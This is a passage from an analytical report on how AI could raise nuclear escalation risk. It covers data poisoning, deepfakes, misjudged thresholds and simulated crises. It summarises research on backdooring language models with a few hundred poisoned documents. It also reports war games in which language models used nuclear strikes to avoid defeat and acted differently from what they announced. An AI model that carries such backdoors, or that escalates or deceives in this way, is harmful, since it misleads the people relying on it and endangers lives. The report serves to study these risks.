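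Adversaries can also reach insiders more easily than before. Shaw and colleagues explain that screening of nuclear personnel is based on the assumption that people's weaknesses do not depend on what an adversary does. But an adversary can now buy or steal personal data about these personnel and use AI to send each of them a tailored message, perhaps through an unmonitored private account. The adversary might then distract or mislead many people at once without recruiting any of them as a spy.

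### What research on attacks against AI shows

Researchers have deliberately fooled machine-learning programs in laboratory experiments. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tampered with the training data of a road-sign program so that it made a similar mistake whenever a sign had a small sticker on it, but otherwise worked normally. The fault still reduced the program's accuracy after they retrained it for a different task.

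Training a model on more data does not necessarily protect it from poisoning. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden fault in language models of several sizes. About 250 corrupted documents were enough for each size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The fault was trivial and only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some risks of using AI in the nuclear field are inherent in machine learning. Poisoning seems to be one of them, because a program that learns from data can be corrupted through that data.

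These results apply only partly to missile warning. Researchers often know how the program they are attacking works, or can try many inputs and watch the results. An outsider could not easily do either with a secret classifier on an isolated network, and might never learn whether an attempt had succeeded. A false missile would also have to resemble a real one in satellite data for several minutes and later on radar, whereas a stop sign stands still in front of a camera. Many of the programs now in service probably use hand-written rules, which have no training data to poison.

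Isolation is less useful against other kinds of interference. It does not stop spoofing, because sensors have to take in signals from outside. Someone also has to bring software updates and new data into an isolated system, and these can carry malicious code, as a flash drive did when it infected a classified network in 2008.

The published research on tampering applies most directly to language models that help write intelligence summaries, because they are trained on text that outsiders can influence and may also process new outside text every day. These tools are peripheral to the nuclear system, and there is much less public evidence about weaknesses in the software that tracks missiles.

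American commanders expect AI to be used in such attacks as well as targeted by them. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said the government was working to protect its data sets from attacks by AI agents, which he said "are coming" (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). He was speaking about military intelligence in general and did not mention nuclear warning.

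### What auditors found

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, reports that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could threaten the mission of nearly every weapon system then under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Program officials told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic, according to FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says*.

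The Center for Public Integrity's *Military's weapons are vulnerable to hacking* (2018) notes that the Pentagon began routine checks of new weapon systems only in 2014, and that many systems had never had one. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that the Pentagon had received warnings since 1991 and more or less ignored at least six of them.

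The audit covered all the military services and systems in space, but its public version does not identify the systems that testers broke into, so readers can't tell whether missile-warning computers were among them. The tests are at least nine years old, and the Pentagon has had time to fix the vulnerabilities they revealed. But GAO thought these were probably only a fraction of the total, because the tests were limited.

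In 2021, GAO reported that only the Air Force, of the four military services it reviewed, had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts. Contractors mostly build what the contract specifies. If a contract doesn't require protection for a classifier's training data, the military may have no right to inspect how the contractor stored it.

These audits suggest that a military system may be insecure even if it is important or secret. They don't show that an intruder could control a nuclear warning system, which would be much harder than breaking into one weapon.

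### If the victim finds the intruder

An intruder could cause a nuclear crisis without producing a false signal. A state that finds foreign code in its warning system may not be able to tell whether the intruder wanted to read its data or to disable the system before an attack, because the same access could serve either purpose. If the state assumes an attack is coming, it may feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses the ability to.

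Schneider describes how a state might strike first if it became so worried about its NC3 that it no longer trusted its second-strike capability or its picture of events. She considers this more dangerous when one side is already much weaker. Her example is North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law threatens a preemptive strike if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon.

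But states have usually reacted to cyberattacks with restraint. Schneider also describes scholars who have studied past cyber operations and found little evidence that these operations cause escalation. They argue that cyberattacks provoke less emotion and leave governments more room to bargain. Four months after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, for example, the United States responded by imposing sanctions on Russia and expelling ten diplomats. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) found in a wargame with 580 players that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first.

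This evidence is fairly reassuring about peacetime. Great powers spy on each other constantly, so discovering espionage is very weak evidence of an imminent attack. If a country at war found code that could suppress its warnings, that would be stronger evidence, but no such case is publicly known. Removing the code could also be dangerous, because taking infected computers offline would leave the country with less warning just when it most feared an attack.

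A military that expects intrusions might react to them more calmly. IDA, a research institute that works mainly for the Pentagon, published a paper arguing that the United States can openly assume that hostile actors will compromise its NC3 short of war and still deter a nuclear attack. If officers accept that assumption, they have less reason to treat every intrusion as a sign that missiles are coming.

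### If leaders stop trusting the system

The possibility of tampering can affect a decision even if no tampering occurs, because it makes every warning less credible. On the invented crisis day in the Bayes example, the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 before any warning, and a joint warning from satellites and an independent radar was 99.9 percent likely to be real.

Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that someone has planted a false attack in both sets of data that day. The chance that the joint warning is real then falls to about 50 percent. Better sensors can't raise it, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about tampering. Waiting makes a leader less likely to retaliate by mistake, but more likely to dismiss a true warning.

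Doubt about the warning system can also make a leader more willing to act on weak evidence. On the same crisis day, if satellites that detect 99.9 percent of attacks show nothing, the chance that an attack is under way is only about one in a million. If an attacker would have a 10 percent chance of blinding the satellites first, that figure rises to about one in 10,000, which is still very small but 100 times higher. A frightened leader might then take seriously a rumor or a faint radar echo that they would have had good reason to ignore if they trusted the satellites.

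Doubt about a warning could lead a leader to wait or to launch, probably depending on whether the country has second-strike capability. A leader who has it can wait, but one who expects to lose the whole arsenal in the first attack may feel unable to risk waiting.

Schneider concludes that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions carry the greatest risk of escalation. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she warns that the risk of data manipulation grows as intelligence and surveillance networks become more entangled with AI. Her argument is theoretical, but arithmetic supports part of it, because even a small chance of tampering can cancel most of the benefit of having two independent sensors.

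### Fake video and audio of leaders

Deepfakes have already appeared in a war involving a nuclear power. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a widely shared video seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with a video of his own. In June 2023, television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake address in which Putin declared a full mobilization. The Kremlin blamed hackers for the broadcast.

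In the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) cites both fakes and argues that a similar one could deceive the leader of a nuclear state. The US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and may see deepfakes on a personal phone before any analyst has checked them. Officials trying to verify a warning may also look at social media and foreign news for context. Dumbacher's most extreme scenario is a deepfake that convinces a leader that an enemy's first strike has begun.

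That scenario is the least convincing part of the argument, at least for a country with good warning systems, because a video can't make satellites and radars detect missiles. Dumbacher's other examples are more plausible. She suggests that a deepfake could lead an American leader to mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on US allies. In the Russian case, the sensors would detect real missiles, and the deepfake would mislead the leader about why they were launched. Tracking data would eventually show where the missiles were going, but perhaps only after several frightening minutes.

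The Zelensky and Putin fakes are weak evidence that leaders are easy to deceive. Both seem to have targeted the public or soldiers, and there is no sign that either fooled a head of government. People exposed both within hours, but that would be too slow for a leader considering launch on warning.

The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* describes how someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 to try to get information directly from his counterparts. It also describes AI-generated half-truths that circulated in May of that year while India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were attacking each other. Neither episode is known to have affected a nuclear decision.

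Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, has written three hypothetical scenarios in which AI-generated disinformation contributes to nuclear escalation. They involve Taiwan, a US-North Korea confrontation, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Lin claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, 2026). That seems too strong, since no public case shows a deepfake outweighing intelligence in a nuclear crisis.

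Fakes may do more damage by making people doubt real information than by deceiving them. Admiral Bradley said in his August 2026 speech that his staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that people who didn't know about the tricks probably couldn't have told the difference. His larger concern, according to Defense One, was that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. An unnamed US military counterintelligence official told Defense One that every source of information would become "increasingly suspect."

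The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* discusses a related problem called the liar's dividend, in which liars can dismiss real recordings because people know that any recording could be fake. The same doubt could make honest leaders harder to believe in a nuclear crisis. If Russia's president phoned Washington to explain that a missile had been launched by accident, American officials might first have to decide whether the voice was really his. The hotline between Washington and Moscow reduces this risk because it carries written messages over dedicated links, but it would not protect a leader who phoned or appeared on television.

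## How could a rival misread when nuclear weapons would be used?

Leaders can know where every missile and aircraft is and still misjudge a rival's nuclear threshold. If they overestimate the threshold, they may cross it with a conventional attack and cause inadvertent escalation. If they underestimate it, they may mistake an exercise or a precaution for preparations to fire, and consider firing first.

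AI could contribute to such a misreading in three ways. Analysts could build their own assumptions into a model of the rival's intentions. A state might not know how much of its rival's warning and response is automated, and so not know what would trigger a response. Militaries that use AI in a conventional war could threaten a rival's nuclear forces without intending to. Each is harder to avoid because nuclear states deliberately keep their thresholds for nuclear use partly vague.

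### Why states keep their thresholds vague

If a government announced exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response, an enemy would know which attacks it could make without provoking one. If the enemy made one of the named attacks anyway, the government would have to use nuclear weapons or show that it had been bluffing.

France is the most open about why it keeps its threshold for nuclear use vague. It threatens nuclear retaliation against any state that attacks its "vital interests", but does not define them. The French government wrote in its July 2025 National Strategic Review that deterrence aims to sow doubt in an adversary's mind (collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026, "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be."

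France also plans for the possibility that a rival misjudges its vital interests. If a state attacked because of such a mistake, France could carry out a single nuclear strike as a warning. French planners evidently think the mistake is possible enough to prepare for, and they accept that risk so that they can stay ambiguous about what those interests are.

### What each state has declared

President Vladimir Putin set Russia's current conditions for using nuclear weapons in a decree he signed on November 19, 2024, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published in English as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Its principles include keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Russia reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack on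 Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. For a conventional attack, the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The new wording seems to lower the threshold, but Russia has not defined "critical".

Two of the decree's conditions for nuclear use depend directly on early warning. The first, mentioned earlier, concerns ballistic missiles. The second is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons that cross Russia's border. Under either condition, Russia could use nuclear weapons before anything landed. The decree does not define "reliable" or "massive", and it does not require the incoming weapons to be nuclear. A further condition covers attacks on infrastructure, presumably including warning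 radars, whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

Russia says these conditions make nuclear use possible, and its conduct suggests that it does not treat them as automatic triggers. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night and struck Russian warning radars and bomber bases, yet Russia has not used nuclear weapons. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, interprets the decree as an attempt to intimidate NATO that does not make nuclear use in the current war more likely. Events so far support that reading. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not destroy Russia's arsenal, so Russia might react very differently to the same strikes by the United States.

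The American position takes some effort to determine because the Pentagon has not published a full review of nuclear policy since 2022. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new review and that the declaratory policy from President Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Under that policy, from 2018, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. A large enough non-nuclear attack could qualify. The 2018 review's examples include attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems.

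At a 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States named that year's National Defense Strategy and the National Security Strategy as its most recent published policies. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the defense strategy mentions "escalation management", a term absent from the 2018 review. In August 2026, Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, but said a continuing review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use. They gave little indication of whether any new tactical weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Russian and Chinese analysts will therefore have to judge whether declaratory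 policy or the changes in weapons are a better guide to when the United States would use nuclear weapons.

China pledged in a 2019 policy paper not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and repeated its no-first-use commitment in November 2025. The Chinese government calls this pledge the most practical form of transparency, but a rival cannot verify an intention. Foreign analysts have asked whether China would treat a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as the start of a nuclear war. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel describe Chinese strategists who see some value in leaving this unclear, because the doubt might deter such an attack.

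India also has a no-first-use policy, announced in 2003, with an exception for a major chemical or biological attack. In 2019 its defence minister said that what happened in the future would depend on circumstances. Pakistan rejects no first use and has never published a full doctrine. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, told visiting Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. He did not specify how much territory or how much of its forces Pakistan would have to lose.

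| State | Could a conventional attack bring a nuclear response? | Could an attack on warning or command systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes, if it critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Yes, if it would disrupt a nuclear response |
| United States | Yes, in "extreme circumstances" | Yes, according to the 2018 review |
| China | No, according to its pledge | No, according to its pledge, though outsiders have doubts |
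| India | No, according to its 2003 policy | No, according to its 2003 policy |
| Pakistan | Yes, by Kidwai's account | Not stated |

### When a model learns the analyst's assumptions

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) gives an example from Western analysis of Russia. Some analysts believed that Russia planned to exploit a gap in American weapons by using a small nuclear bomb when the United States had only large ones to answer with. Specialists in Russian military doctrine found no such reasoning and concluded that Russia expected American restraint because a regional war near Russia's borders would matter less to Americans than to Russians.

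AI could make it harder to notice that analysts have misread when a rival would use nuclear weapons. Suppose analysts label thousands of past Russian statements and exercises as "bluff", "warning" or "preparation for use", and engineers train a model on the labels. If the analysts misunderstood Russian strategy, the model will learn their misunderstanding. When it labels a new exercise as a bluff, the analysts may take this as independent support for their view, even though the model learned from their own labels.

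A model also cannot learn where a threshold lies from past cases, because no state has ever used nuclear weapons in response to a rival crossing one. Every recorded case of a state defying a nuclear threat ended without a nuclear response, so a program that always predicted "no nuclear response" would have been right every time. Even if analysts collected 30 comparable cases from the war in Ukraine, none of which led to a nuclear response, the chance of such a response in each case could still be almost 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The cases also aren't really comparable, because a state that has tolerated 30 small steps may not tolerate a large one.

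SIPRI's researchers make a related distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle that a program can solve because the missile obeys physical laws, but a rival's resolve is a mystery that the program has to infer from behavior, which may be meant to mislead. Zatsepina describes a Russian military concept called reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that the opponent's own reasoning leads to the decision Russia wants. A model trained on Russian speeches and military journals would take in some material written for that purpose.

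Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, whom Zatsepina cites, suggest that AI could help leaders consider more scenarios and better understand an adversary's motives and red lines. This seems achievable if analysts ask a model for several competing explanations of an event, but much less likely if they ask for the probability that Russia will use nuclear weapons and treat the answer as a measurement.

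### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet KGB, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. It was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad had lists of things to watch, such as lighted windows in defense ministries at night and the movements of senior officials.

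Some items on the lists reflected Soviet assumptions more than Western practice. British blood donors weren't paid, but according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, Moscow asked its officers there to watch for a rise in the price paid to donors.

The associated computer model, VRYAN, had a more serious flaw than the slanted reports already described. It used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House. The report was declassified in 2015. The KGB reportedly considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

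That figure measured relative strength, and the KGB treated it as a warning of attack only because it assumed that the United States would strike if it got far enough ahead. More accurate data would not have corrected this assumption. American history gave some reason to doubt it, since the United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. It involved few troops, but it included new procedures for authorizing nuclear use and periods of radio silence. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy new American nuclear missiles in West Germany.

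During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and US intelligence later reported that some had prepared nuclear bombs for their aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but recommended against raising the American alert, and the exercise ended on schedule.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It credited Perroots with a fortunate decision based on instinct. But a 1984 American intelligence estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used records from former Soviet allies to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise,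 and that RYAN was not yet a working warning system. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been deputy chief of the Soviet general staff, later said he did not remember Able Archer.

The alert of the Soviet air units is the best evidence that the danger was real, but a cautious commander might take the same steps during any large enemy exercise. It seems most likely that some Soviet officials were seriously worried but nobody was close to ordering a strike. If so, NATO's planners had still not understood how their exercise might look from Moscow. The problem persists, since Russia's 2024 decree lists large military exercises near its borders among the main military risks.

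The Soviet Union could also check RYAN's assumptions against reports from spies. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, says he reported at the time that NATO was not preparing to attack. An agent who could read NATO's plans had direct evidence of its intentions, which calculations of relative strength could not provide.

### When nobody knows what is automatic

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of nuclear retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had helped develop such systems. Soviet leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch command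 rockets. These would fly across the country and transmit orders that would launch the surviving nuclear missiles.

By this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the crew still had to act. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version, but Hoffman found that they rejected it. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in operation. There seems to be no public evidence that it now uses machine learning.

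The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and outsiders learned how it worked only in the 1990s. A secret system cannot deter an attack. Suppose an attacker believes that killing the Soviet leadership would give it an 80 percent chance of escaping retaliation. A hidden backup might reduce the real chance to 1 percent, but the attacker would still act on the 80 percent estimate, so the backup would make the war worse without making it less likely.

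The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves, as Nicholas Thompson argued in a 2009 article for *Wired*. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if everyone in Moscow died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have made a false alert less dangerous, as submarines at sea do. But it also created a new risk. If the sensors made an error during a crisis, a few officers in a bunker, unable to reach anyone, might have had to decide whether the country had been destroyed.

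A rival could also misjudge the danger from a system it knows about only in part. In September 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack set off an explosion at a Russian ammunition depot so large that earthquake monitors detected it. The explosion probably would not have met any of Perimeter's conditions for a launch, even if Russia had switched the system on and its communications were failing, because Hoffman describes sensors that also look for light and radiation. But a foreign planner cannot be sure how Russia has changed the system since Hoffman described it, and might either ignore a real danger or imagine one.

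Rivals would probably be more uncertain about the role of newer AI systems in warning and analysis than in launch decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, Chris McGuire says that AI "has to be throughout" the US nuclear command, control and communications complex, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Zatsepina quotes experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research center who similarly wanted, in 2021, AI to analyze the military and political situation while officials kept the final decision. Pranay Vaddi, the other podcast guest, says that how AI is entering each country's military is "obviously a well-kept secret." So even if both governments are honest about human control, neither knows how much the other's software will have determined before a person sees anything.

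States often signal restraint through actions. Suppose a general halts an advance for a day to show that the war's aims are limited. An enemy analyst might notice the pause and understand it, but a program that scores the threat by counting troops near the border would give the same score as the day before. The general may then conclude that the enemy has seen the gesture and rejected it. If the general knew that software had produced the assessment, the obvious alternative would be to send a direct message.

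A state that suspects its rival of automating may also give its own commanders less time to check a warning, because it expects the rival to respond in seconds. If each side overestimates the other's speed, both could end up with faster and less careful procedures.

### When conventional AI reaches nuclear forces

The entanglement of nuclear and conventional weapons creates a risk of misreading even when both sides keep AI out of nuclear decisions. SIPRI's researchers cite Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. China's DF-26 missile can also carry either kind. A targeting program could correctly identify every such launcher from satellite images without determining which ones carried nuclear warheads.

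Suppose the United States were fighting China over Taiwan and used AI to find missiles that threatened its ships. The program might list 200 launchers, and commanders might destroy most of them within days, intending only to protect the fleet. Chinese leaders would lose a large part of their medium-range nuclear force. They could reasonably wonder whether this was the first stage of an attack on their whole nuclear arsenal, and they would have little time to find out.

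As a safeguard, a military could give the program a list of nuclear sites to avoid. Compiling the list would require very good intelligence on the rival's nuclear forces, and the military could also use it to choose targets for a first strike. A rival that discovered the list might not believe it was meant to protect those sites.

India and Pakistan had a scare of this kind during their conflict in May 2025, when India struck Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters of the organization that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The *New York Times* quoted a former American official who said Pakistan could have read the strike as a warning that India could destroy its nuclear command. India presented its strikes as conventional attacks on military targets. The crisis ended with a ceasefire the same day Nur Khan was hit. There is no public evidence that AI selected the base, but faster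 targeting would give officials less time to notice what is near a target.

AI may also threaten nuclear forces by making them easier to find. SIPRI's researchers expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile silos and dispersed airfields at nearly the same time. They think smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They also suggest concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear buildup.

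Leaders' beliefs about what AI can do could matter as much as its actual capabilities. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that AI could make decision-makers overconfident that an enemy's nuclear forces are vulnerable to a first strike. The enemy might also believe its forces are vulnerable. A state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early, even if its rival's software is much worse than advertised.

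The United States and a rival could see the same weapon differently. American planners may reserve two or three nuclear warheads for one mobile missile launcher because they can't be sure where it will be. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Vaddi suggests that conventional drones already loitering nearby could destroy the launcher instead. That might eventually allow the United States to have fewer nuclear weapons, which would be good for arms control. But to the country that owns the launchers, the drones would look like the start of a nuclear first strike, and one that an American president might find easier to order.

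The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) similarly argues that existing American plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch encourage Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis. Colby has reportedly said he wants to put less emphasis on these plans, but Moscow and Beijing might find that hard to believe if the United States got much better at finding mobile launchers.

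### Would AI widen the gap between Russian and Western ideas?

Zatsepina mainly argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that AI would amplify the difference. Western strategists usually mean a threat to respond if an opponent attacks. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers military and non-military pressure in both peace and war, including acting early to hold an opponent back.

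Russia might, for example, disperse its missile launchers and jam satellites early in a crisis to discourage NATO from getting involved. Russian officers could regard this as deterrence, but a Western program built on Western categories might classify it as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert. A Russian program might then classify the higher alert as the aggression that Russia had been trying to prevent, even though both programs were working as designed.

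This mechanism is plausible, but no one has shown it happening. Zatsepina presents the argument as conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Human analysts also misread Russian strategy, so AI would mainly add speed and an appearance of objectivity. Her contrast between Russia and a West that prefers transparency is also too sharp, since Macron boasts of unclear red lines and the United States has never defined its "extreme circumstances".

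The strongest reply to these worries is that vagueness makes rivals careful. Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, argued that nuclear weapons are so destructive that states avoid even a small risk of provoking their use. If leaders don't know where the threshold is, they should stay well away from it. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this view. The United States and its allies increased the range and power of the weapons they sent in small steps, partly because they were unsure how Russia would respond. President Biden did not let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024, nearly three years into the war.

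But they were cautious because they knew how uncertain they were. If a model had estimated the chance of a nuclear response at 2 percent, they might have moved faster, even though the real threshold would have been just as unclear. France's policy deters adversaries by leaving them unsure when France would use nuclear weapons. Software that appears to remove that doubt would weaken the deterrent without making anyone better informed. Developers could reduce this problem by having the model show a wide range of estimates and the assumptions behind each one.

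A vague threshold also encourages caution only when leaders realize they are near it. Biden's advisers knew that long-range missiles were sensitive and argued about them for months. An officer approving a strike on a radar that a program has labeled conventional wouldn't know there was anything to debate, because the screen doesn't show that the radar also watches for nuclear missiles.

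## What have experiments with simulated nuclear crises found?

Researchers can't observe AI models in a real nuclear crisis, so they study simulated ones. In some experiments, large language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states or advise them. In others, people read about a nuclear threat and say how they would respond. None of these experiments tests a warning system, and the results depend heavily on the rules and wording the researchers chose.

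*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two best-known early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Much newer models have replaced the ones in both studies.

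### Payne's tournament

The most widely reported experiment appears in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a February preprint by a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in all.

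The players led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose an action without seeing its opponent's choice. The action didn't have to match the announced intention.

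The actions came from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 moves in order of severity. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last 10 were nuclear. Payne's program gave each move a number but showed the models only written descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target as 450, a nuclear threat against major cities as 850, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centers as 1,000.

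Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose any nuclear move, even an announcement, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The program told only the model whose move had changed that the change was an accident.

### What the 95 and 86 percent figures count

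The tournament's best-known result is that models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but accounts differ on which. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

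The Tom's Hardware account is closer to the preprint. Payne counts the games in which at least one side's action reached 450 or higher, and calls this tactical nuclear use. The one exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond 125 in 40 turns. Milder nuclear signaling occurred in every game, and both sides did it in 95 percent of games, which may explain the university's wording.

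The figure may overstate how often states used nuclear weapons, because two of the moves above 450 are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened strategic nuclear attack without the full consequences of nuclear war. If these were three separate games in which no state used a nuclear weapon, the count would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 percent.

The 86 percent figure for unintended escalation is the share of games, 18 of 21, that had at least one random accident generated by the program. It does not mean that 86 percent of escalations were unintended, or that the models lost control of events that often. With a 10 percent chance of an accident on each nuclear move, a game with 20 such moves has an 88 percent chance of at least one. The figure therefore mostly reflects the accident rate Payne chose and the number of nuclear moves the models made.

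Two of the three strategic (all-out) nuclear attacks were also accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the program raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose a strategic attack deliberately, although a Tom's Hardware headline describes all three as strikes launched by the models. According to some of the preprint's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but according to repeated explanations in the main text, it did not.

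### Deadlines and misjudgments

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended on a fixed turn, and the side holding more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely reached 450. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won six of eight. In one of these games, it was losing on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

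GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict this change. In one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch a maximum conventional effort but stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead ordered the tactical strikes that the accident turned into all-out war. In another, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

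Claude could lose a game it had been winning if it badly underestimated just once what its opponent would do. This danger was hard to see from its average accuracy. Two-thirds of its predictions fell within 50 points of what its opponent did, and only 6 percent were at least 200 points too low.

The models also misread their opponents' accidental escalations as deliberate aggression, as people often do. After an accidental escalation, a model could have told its opponent that the move was unintended, and its instructions prompted it to consider doing so, but no model did. A real government that made such a mistake would have strong reasons to admit it, although its rival might not believe the admission.

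### How much did the rules cause?

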